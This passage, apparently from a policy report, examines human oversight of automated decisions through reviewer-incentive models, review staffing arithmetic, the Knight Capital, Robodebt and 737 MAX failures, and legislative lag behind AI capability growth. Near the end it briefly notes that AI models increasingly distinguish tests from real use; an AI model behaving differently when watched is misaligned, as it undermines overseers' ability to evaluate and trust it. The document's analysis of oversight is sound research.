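If this worker, who is poor at spotting the AI's mistakes, has a system that is right 60% of the time, delegating everything unchecked returns 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so the worker carries on by hand. If the system improves to 65%, that return rises to 3.1 and the worker delegates everything. The share of correct results then drops from 75% to 65%. The institution gains 14 from a correct result, loses 12 from a wrong one and bears 30% of the effort cost, so its return falls from 6.9 to 4.9.

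Checking also becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time, and a check costs the worker 0.3 units and catches half the errors. Redoing a failed task is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2 = 8.5 to the worker, so the check is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 8.5, or about 0.21. That is less than the check costs, so the worker skips it. The same check would be worth 0.47 to the institution, at a cost of only 0.09. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents another model in which workers put in no more effort, and often less, as AI assistance improves.

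In the basic model, these switches are abrupt, so a manager might see careful work one month and none the next. They become gradual if delegating more of the work carries a growing penalty. An institution can also reward workers for checks it can observe. In the example, a reward of 0.1 per check makes checking worthwhile for the worker and still leaves the institution better off. This is difficult in practice because a manager can observe how long a file stayed open, but not whether anyone thought about it.

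Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got 44.7% completely right alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone got 36.8%. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors, despite spending an average of 117 seconds per case. But these percentages represent 17, 15 and 14 cases, so the 9.3% depends on a difference of one X-ray between the clinician with AI and the AI alone. The model also assumes that a reviewer never overturns a correct answer, which rules out results like the one with the hotel reviews. It is therefore more useful for explaining why reviewers stop checking than for estimating how well they check.

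### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people cannot, the requirement offers false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed tool because a caseworker will have the last word, and when the tool errs, the agency and the supplier can blame the caseworker.

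Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and evidence. An agency that could not show that its caseworkers catch errors could no longer cite them as a safeguard.

One reply is that a reviewer does more than catch errors. A claimant who explains her circumstances to a person can raise something the system never considered, and somebody has to answer her. This argument is strong for appeals, where the reviewer receives new information, but weak when an official sees only the system's own summary. Another reply is that some of the evidence for poor oversight comes from unmotivated online workers, so it would be unwise to give up on trained staff. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency with capable reviewers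 could test them and publish the results.

A harder objection is that institutional review takes time and expertise that many agencies lack. If legislators repealed oversight duties first, people would lose a weak protection before they gained a stronger one. It would be safer to keep the duty and add the evidence requirement. Article 14 goes partway toward this by mentioning automation bias, but an overseer who knows about the bias may still have 200 files to clear by the evening and too little time to check each one.

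### Reviewing 10,000 decisions a day

Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*. If an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each, the reviews take about 333 hours a day. That would require about 42 people working eight hours without a break, or 56 if each can concentrate on reviewing for six hours a day.

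The table compares this with two schemes that take less staff time, assuming eight-hour days and a system that gets 1% of decisions wrong, or 100 a day. In the second scheme, staff decide a random 5% of cases themselves before seeing the system's answer. The third assumes that people make 50 appeals a day, and that the 12 appeals from people the system has wronged all succeed.

| Scheme | Time per case | Full-time reviewers | Errors corrected per day |
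|---|---|---|---|
| Review every decision | 2 minutes | 42 | 9 to 50 |
| Review a random 5% | 20 minutes | 21 | up to 5 |
| Review appeals only | 60 minutes | 7 | 12 |

The range in the first row runs from the clinician's 9.3% catch rate to an optimistic 50%. Even at 50%, review may bring no net gain, because if the reviewers also overturn 0.5% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they add about 50 new errors a day.

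Sampling corrects very few errors directly, but it measures how many there are. In five days the staff would check 2,500 cases and could estimate a 1% error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. They would notice if a new version of the model doubled that rate, and could then fix the cause for everyone. Appeals correct more errors per hour of staff work because claimants find the errors themselves. But appeals reveal little about mistakes in a claimant's favour, or about people too ill, busy or frightened to appeal.

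A sample and an appeals process together need 28 people, a third fewer than reviewing everything, and give the institution much better information. This works only if the institution can undo a wrong decision before serious harm follows. A benefits office can repay a claimant, although she may have missed her rent by then, whereas a hospital cannot undo an operation. Somebody has to review irreversible decisions before they take effect, which means reviewing fewer cases and reviewing each one properly. The same 42 people could spend 40 minutes on each of the 500 most serious cases.

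### When approval is still a decision

Approval is a real decision when the reviewer has some basis for disagreeing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior decides only when she has learned the facts herself, and a reviewer who reads only the AI system's recommendation has not done so. A physician who examines the patient before opening the recommendation can compare it with her own judgement. She also needs time for the examination and the authority to reject the recommendation, and rejecting it must not be harder for her than approving it. Most tired people will approve if every rejection requires a written justification and every approval takes one click.

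A reviewer who has only a veto also has to keep up, because she delegates every decision that she doesn't reach in time.

A low rejection rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are approving decisions without checking them, since the system may be right. Institutions can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors. Airport security services already do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably at least 78%, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones. If she catches only five, the system is in effect making the decisions, even if the law names her as the decision-maker. The institution also has to count how many correct answers she overturns, because someone who rejects everything would catch all 50 errors.

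Some decisions can't meet these conditions, such as each shot a warship's automatic gun fires at incoming missiles. The captain makes the real decision earlier, when he switches the gun to automatic and sets what it may fire at. In such cases, the institution should focus its scrutiny on what it authorizes the system to do, and stop presenting a person's later approval of each action as human control.

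## Cases in which decisions were automated before oversight existed

Few institutions have delegated consequential decisions to AI for long enough to study the results, but many have delegated them to simpler software, and official inquiries have examined some of the failures in detail. Stock markets handed trading to computers for speed, and the Australian government automated debt collection because its staff could check only a fraction of cases. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work because the agency lacked the staff and expertise to do the checking. In all three cases, adequate oversight came only after serious harm, which some of the people involved had the power to prevent.

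### Automated trading

In the 1980s, large American investors adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a computer model tells a fund to sell stock index futures as the market falls. (These are contracts whose value follows a group of shares.) This can limit the losses of a single fund, but when many funds follow the same rule, each fall in prices leads to more selling. If every 1% fall causes enough selling to push prices down by another *k*%, an initial fall of *F*% grows to

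*F* + *kF* + *k*²*F* + … = *F* / (1 − *k*)

A 3% fall becomes 6% when *k* is 0.5 and 15% when *k* is 0.8. If *k* reaches 1, prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or somebody stops the trading.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. A presidential task force concluded that a handful of institutions, many of them using portfolio insurance, had done much of the selling. Economists still dispute how much of the crash the strategy caused, because share prices also fell in countries with little automated trading.

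The task force recommended circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large fall so that people have time to find out what is happening. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved the first ones in October 1988. Trading would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

By 2010 computers were trading in thousandths of a second, while the circuit breakers still applied only to the market as a whole, and only after a 10% fall. On 6 May that year, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published preliminary findings within two weeks and a final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). They described the following sequence:

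1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling about $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Its algorithm aimed to account for 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers hold positions very briefly, bought the futures and resold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.
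3. Other buyers withdrew, and the futures price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.
4. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. The price then stabilised and began to recover.
5. The stock exchanges had no such pause for individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had shut down, which left almost no genuine offers to buy or sell, and some shares traded for one cent or for $100,000.

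Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* summarises the final report's account of this withdrawal from the market. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The futures market recovered after a five-second pause, even though the fund's algorithm was still selling when trading resumed. The stock exchanges had no pause, and their worst prices came after the futures market's pause. The two markets differed in many other ways, but this is still fairly good evidence that a simple automatic limit can work where people are too slow. The staff report's explanation of the crash was incomplete, though. It did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

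The SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual shares within five weeks of the flash crash of May 6, 2010. In November 2010 it adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to have automatic controls against erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits.

That rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

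The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so when the market opened on 1 August, the signal switched it on again on the eighth server. Power Peg kept trading long after each order was complete. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

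Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and people generally did not read them. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, and exceeding it did not stop the router. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace it would have passed the limit in about one second. While the router kept trading, technicians looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

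Knight's compliance department concluded that the firm met the Market Access Rule, but its staff had mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive should have certified that Knight's controls complied with the rule, but he signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply and did not notice the difference. Ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data, but the firm fixed only that fault.

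The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a second technician to check the servers could have prevented the loss. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and merged with another trading firm within a year. In 2014 the SEC required exchanges and other central trading systems to test their software and report failures, but it did not include brokers such as Knight. In 2023 it proposed extending the requirements to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

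The market-wide rules have a mixed record. Since April 2013, price bands have kept individual shares from trading too far from their recent price, and trading across the market has paused after a 7% fall. The market fell that far on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. But on 24 August 2015, the price bands caused nearly 1,300 halts, which made it harder to value many funds.

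In January 2016, China tried to limit panic selling with a circuit breaker that closed the stock market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors appear to have rushed to sell before the market closed, and the authorities dropped the rule after four trading days. A badly designed pause can therefore cause panic selling.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, the Department of Human Services, had long compared the incomes that claimants reported every fortnight with the annual incomes that employers reported to the tax office. When the two did not match, staff investigated, often by contacting the employer. They could handle about 20,000 cases a year, far fewer than the number of mismatches. In 2015 the government adopted a plan to automate the process and recover overpayments dating back to 2010. By the end of 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

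Despite the volume of cases, the department did not have to delegate the decisions. It could have kept checking only the most suspicious cases, but the government had put the plan in its budget and was counting on the money from it.

The scheme, later known as Robodebt, relied on income averaging. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and draws benefits for the second half. She reports everything correctly. The tax office has only her annual total, so the system divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each one, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

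Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. With no income, she is entitled to the full A$500. With an assumed income of A$1,000, her benefit falls by half of A$900, which leaves A$50. The system therefore calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

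Averaging income over the year tended to overstate what claimants earned while on benefits, because people usually claim when they earn less than normal. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, explained in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. It was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

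Claimants could correct the figures, but some had to find payslips from more than five years earlier. If they did not respond, the system used the average. Officials had previously needed evidence of a debt, but the department reversed the burden of proof, so claimants now had to show that they did not owe one.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the royal commission later heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

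In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that using averages alone to calculate a debt would not comply with the law. The proposal that reached the cabinet left out this advice. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Whiteford warned about the averaging in 2017, though he told the ANU Reporter that at the time he had thought officials could not possibly have done it.

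Claimants also won appeals. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department accepted those rulings without appealing, but continued to average other claimants' income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, so other claimants could not cite them. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version. It stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court and the government's Solicitor-General had advised that the practice was unlawful.

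An appeals process can therefore protect the people who use it while the institution keeps harming everyone else. To prevent this, someone needs the duty and the authority to change the underlying rule when appeals succeed. A small check would also have exposed the problem. Even if only half the averaged debts were wrong, staff who picked ten at random and recalculated them from payslips would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least one error.

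The government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in August 2022, nearly three years after it abandoned averaging. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that the method produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) points out that she also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, which were supposed to protect people from such schemes. The Ombudsman had examined Robodebt in 2017 and recommended improvements, such as clearer letters, but did not settle whether it was legal.

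The Standard reported that Holmes made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. At the end of 2024, the government was still consulting on a legal framework for such decisions. Claimants had more success in the courts. The government refunded or cancelled the debts, settled a class action in 2020 and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

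### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing let software on the 737 MAX move part of the aircraft without a command from the pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated to Boeing much of the work of checking whether the aircraft was safe. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

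To compete with the Airbus A320neo, which had more efficient engines, Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737, an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. The engines' size and position could push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

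The FAA has long let qualified employees of manufacturers check designs on its behalf. Regulators elsewhere do the same, because the manufacturers' engineers know the products best and the regulators have few staff. The FAA was supposed to delegate routine items and keep those that were new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers.

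Boeing paid the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure". The committee documented four cases in which these employees knew of a concern about the MAX but did not tell the FAA. Not all of these cases broke the rules, because the FAA often did not require the employees to report such concerns.

The design of MCAS became more dangerous while the FAA was focused on other things. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the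 FAA agreed with the plan.

MCAS could initially move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees in ten seconds. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, according to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*. The programme's managers approved the redesign in March 2016. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with its request to the FAA.

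The first crash could still have been avoided the day before it happened. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warning messages but did not mention the stabilizer or how the crew had regained control. The next day a new crew took off in the same aircraft, tried to counter MCAS as it activated more than 20 times, and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

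In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. According to The Columbian, FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, and began asking Boeing detailed questions about it in January 2019. On 10 March, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the EU and Canada had acted.

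People disagree about how much of this a stricter process would have prevented. The FAA certified the MAX as a modified version of an old aircraft, which exempted it from many newer safety requirements. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked experts whether certifying it as a new aircraft would have made it safer, and they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", arguing that a new certificate would have required modern crew alerts and a wider study of how pilots would respond.

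The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, so the process itself was part of the problem. The FAA had no good way to identify a small addition to an old design that needed close attention. It relied on Boeing to say which features were critical, although Boeing benefited when a feature received less scrutiny. Spinellis argues that an organisation that outsources work must keep enough expertise to specify it, judge its quality and replace the supplier. The FAA no longer had enough expertise to judge MCAS, and it could hardly have replaced Boeing.

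The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA (2022) lists MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated activations and its power over the stabilizer among the safety issues it reviewed. In the revised design, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

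In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve the manufacturers' employees who exercise its powers, and it cannot delegate approval of certain critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Congress later renewed parts of the act and added provisions on training these employees.

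The reforms are still incomplete. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remained open in mid-2026, including one to update the rule on modifying old designs. In October 2026 the FAA certified a larger version of the aircraft, which triggered new safety requirements for the entire MAX fleet, according to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). Under a 2022 law, airlines have three years from that date to install an additional check on the sensor readings. Some aircraft may therefore not have it until October 2029, 11 years after the first crash.

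The FAA has also returned some of Boeing's powers, more carefully than it first granted them. The agency took over the final safety checks on new MAX aircraft in 2019. Boeing and the FAA did these checks in alternate weeks from September 2025, and because their findings were similar, the FAA let Boeing resume all of them in July 2026 (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026). An institution could test an AI system in the same way before it stops doing the work itself. But the comparison covered finished aircraft, so it cannot show whether Boeing would now tell the FAA about a dangerous change to a design. The reforms also did not prevent a manufacturing failure in January 2024, when a panel flew off a MAX in mid-flight.

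### How long oversight took

The table shows how long each response took, starting from the first clear failure. For Robodebt, the starting point is the heavy public criticism at the end of 2016, although the government's lawyers had warned of the problem two years earlier.

| Case | First clear failure | First binding limit | Lasting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 crash | October 1987 | Circuit breakers (12 months) | The same circuit breakers, later revised |
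| 2010 crash | May 2010 | Pauses for individual shares (5 weeks) | Price bands (35 months) |
| Knight Capital | August 2012 | Already in force, but Knight did not comply | Testing rule for exchanges, but not brokers (27 months) |
| Robodebt | December 2016 | End of debts based on averages alone (35 months) | No general law on automated decisions by the end of 2024 (8 years) |
| 737 MAX | October 2018 | Grounding (4.5 months) | Certification law (26 months) |

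These lags exclude the time before anyone noticed a failure. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash, and Robodebt ran for about as long before it attracted heavy criticism.

Limits came fastest where a regulator could stop the activity and the harm was obvious. A collapse in share prices is visible within minutes and costs wealthy investors money. Robodebt's victims received their letters separately, and many assumed the mistake was their own. The government also ran the scheme, so ministers would have had to end their own program and give up the savings.

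The lasting rules matter more than the emergency limits for the fourth premise, that institutions need more time than they have. Congress took 26 months to pass the certification law. In that time, an AI time horizon that doubles every 196 days would grow about 16-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days would grow nearly 500-fold. If legislators took as long to respond to an accident involving AI, institutions might by then be using systems far more capable than the one that caused it.

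Some rules are more likely than others to remain effective when an automated system changes. A market-wide circuit breaker does not depend on how an algorithm works, so regulators can apply it to trading programs that did not exist in 1988. The same is true of a limit on a broker's total exposure. The FAA's approval of MCAS, by contrast, depended on the agency's knowledge of the design, which one late change made out of date. Institutions that expect to change AI systems often should therefore start with limits on what any system may do, such as how much money it can commit in an hour.

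More time would not have helped in every case. Australian officials continued despite legal advice, tribunal rulings and public criticism. Knight had more than a year to comply with a clear rule. In both cases, nobody with the authority to intervene had a strong enough reason to do so. Delaying AI adoption will not make institutions safer if that remains true.

### Limits of the comparison

Official inquiries investigate disasters, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often delegation fails. Aircraft have landed themselves in fog for decades, and banks let software block suspicious card payments every day. Automated trading has made it cheaper to buy and sell shares. Even while the FAA was delegating to manufacturers, American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. People have also set limits before any disaster, as when biologists paused some recombinant DNA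 experiments in 1974 and when states kept nuclear launch decisions in human hands.

Finding weak oversight in every failure also does not prove that weak oversight was the cause. If nine out of ten failed systems had poor oversight, but so did nine out of ten successful ones, poor oversight would not help predict failure. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the missed warnings look more obvious than they were. Knight's staff, for example, may have received thousands of harmless automated emails before the 97 that mattered.

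The details within each case are better evidence. Knight's seven updated servers worked properly until technicians removed the new code, while the one nobody had checked failed. The crew who cut power to the stabilizer landed safely, and the next crew, who did not know about this remedy, crashed the same aircraft. These comparisons do not give a failure rate, but they show that specific, fairly cheap safeguards would have made a difference.

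None of the three systems used AI in the modern sense. MCAS had one task and Robodebt relied on a single formula, so investigators could establish exactly what had gone wrong. A single court ruling against income averaging could cover everyone the method had affected. An AI system that weighs each claim differently may make unlawful decisions without following any one rule that a court could strike down. One general-purpose model can also serve welfare offices, banks and hospitals at once, so a fault in it could affect sectors that separate regulators oversee.

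AI systems also change more often than aircraft. The FAA missed Boeing's late redesign even though an aircraft takes years to develop and the manufacturer has to document its design. The supplier of an AI model may replace it several times a year, and even the supplier may not know in advance how the new version's decisions will differ. Institutions would have to repeat at least some of their tests after each change.

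In some respects, however, AI may be safer than the older software. Robodebt's formula could not account for a woman losing her job in June, whereas a language model with access to her file might notice and ask for her payslips. An AI system could also have read Knight's 97 emails as they arrived. But Spinellis warns that an AI agent is often less likely than a conscientious employee to object to an instruction that is formally correct but absurd. Some of the staff who worked on Robodebt told their managers that the debts were wrong. The managers ignored them, but the staff's testimony later helped the Royal Commission establish what the department had known.

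## How fast laws and regulators respond

The fourth premise is that institutions need more time to prepare for safe delegation than they have before refusing to delegate becomes impractical. Some of the preparation needs no new law; a benefits office, for example, could start recalculating a sample of its claims tomorrow. But it usually takes legislation to give claimants a right of appeal that the office can't withdraw, or to make suppliers liable for their models' errors.

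### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that machines and other material things change first, and that the customs and laws around them adapt later. He called the delay "cultural lag". In one of his main examples, machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but states did not begin to pass lasting compensation laws until around 1910.

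The sociologist C. Wright Mills objected that claims about lag disguise a value judgement as a statement about time. Anyone who calls the law 40 years late has already decided which law was needed. The same applies to AI, since someone who thinks ordinary negligence law covers AI agents well enough will see little lag.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Faster legislation would not solve this problem, because legislators who act early still lack that information. Collingridge advised favoring technologies that people can alter or abandon cheaply, and learning from small mistakes.

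The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. In *The Moral Check* (2026), Amin, Zinaida and Ali credit the idea to Collingridge and to a 2011 work by Gary Marchant and colleagues.

Whether the gap is widening depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a law always takes *L* months and a capability doubles every *d* months. By the time the law takes effect, the capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times what it was at the start. The difference grows with each new law, but the ratio grows only if laws take longer or the technology speeds up. AI has sped up by METR's measure, with time horizons doubling about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019.

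### Dating the AI laws

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. The table shows how long each later stage took to arrive.

| Stage | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament agrees its position | June 2023 | 26 |
| Parliament and governments reach a deal | December 2023 | 32 |
| Final adoption | May 2024 | 37 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
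| First bans apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those rules | August 2026 | 63 |

More than 40% of the 63 months came after adoption. Legislators built in most of that delay to give companies and regulators time to prepare.

The rules for high-risk uses were also due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest, which would be 79 months after the Act was first proposed. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that some key high-risk rules had been delayed. These rules include the Article 14 duty on human oversight, so the part of the Act most relevant to delegated decisions is among the last to apply.

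American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. It replaced SB 1047, a bill Wiener introduced in February 2024 that Newsom vetoed. Counting from that earlier bill, California took 23 months to bring a law into effect.

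New York's RAISE Act took almost as long. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, less than six months after enactment, but its annual independent audits do not start until 2028.

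### What nine doublings mean

METR originally estimated that time horizons, the length of task AI systems can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, they would have doubled nine times, growing about 500-fold, in the 63 months between the EU's proposal of the law and the start of its enforcement powers. The next table applies the same calculation to other intervals.

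| Interval | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement | 63 | 500-fold |
| ChatGPT's launch to EU enforcement | 44 | 80-fold |
| SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 in force | 23 | 10-fold |
| RAISE Act, introduction to effect | 22 | 9-fold |
| SB 53, introduction to effect | 12 | 3-fold |

The second row is arguably the fairer measure for the EU, because the 2021 proposal covered matters such as facial recognition, and negotiators developed the rules for general-purpose models later, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

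The doubling time may now be shorter than seven months. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* cites two studies that put it at about four months since 2024. If task horizons doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months afterwards, they grew about 5,000-fold during the EU's 63 months. McGuire also predicts that the best models will be 250 times "more capable" by the 2028 American election. That is about eight doublings of task length, but a model that completes tasks 250 times as long isn't 250 times as capable in any sense a regulator could use.

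The 500-fold figure has similar limits. It describes software tasks at 50% reliability, and agents may have improved far less at judging hardship or planning applications. It also doesn't measure how much harm grew or how outdated the law was when it arrived. Some rules, such as a duty to report serious incidents, apply to weak and strong models alike. But the figure does show that legislators can't assume the systems they study while drafting will resemble the ones they will regulate. Any rule that depends on a description of what AI can do will probably need revision before it takes effect.

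These intervals allow a rough test of the fourth premise. If the earlier extrapolation holds, AI systems would reach 99% reliability on a working day's tasks in mid to late 2028 at the faster pace and around 2031 at the slower one. A law proposed in December 2026 would take effect at the end of 2027 if it moved as fast as SB 53, in October 2028 at the RAISE Act's pace, and in March 2032 at the EU's. The premise holds for a comprehensive statute on the European model, but a narrow law could still take effect in time. Hospitals and courts may also have longer, because they can mostly keep refusing to delegate decisions after the systems become reliable.

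### Where the time goes

AI capabilities improve rapidly, while the evidence legislators need about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Testing has also become less informative, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most risk management remains voluntary.

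The International AI Safety Report, with contributions from more than 100 experts, had one finding that was already out of date when it came out in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that same month, was 70 minutes, more than twice as long.

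Negotiation and veto points add further delay. In the EU, the Parliament and 27 governments had to agree on one text. In the United States, a bill can fail without ever coming to a vote. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bipartisan bill in April 2026 to require safety tests of AI models. According to Parekh's summary of the Times report, the bill had stalled by late September, along with dozens of others, and the responsible committee's chairman said a vote on AI legislation would probably wait until 2027.

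Some of the delay caused by California's veto of SB 1047 was useful. Governor Newsom commissioned an expert report after the veto, and SB 53 drew on it when it passed a year later with much less opposition.

A general law also has to be made specific enough to follow. In 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies to turn the AI Act's high-risk requirements into technical standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission cited the missing standards as a reason for postponing the rules. A company told to ensure "effective" oversight can reasonably ask what it has to build. Without standards, enforcing the duty on time would have left courts to settle much of that question.

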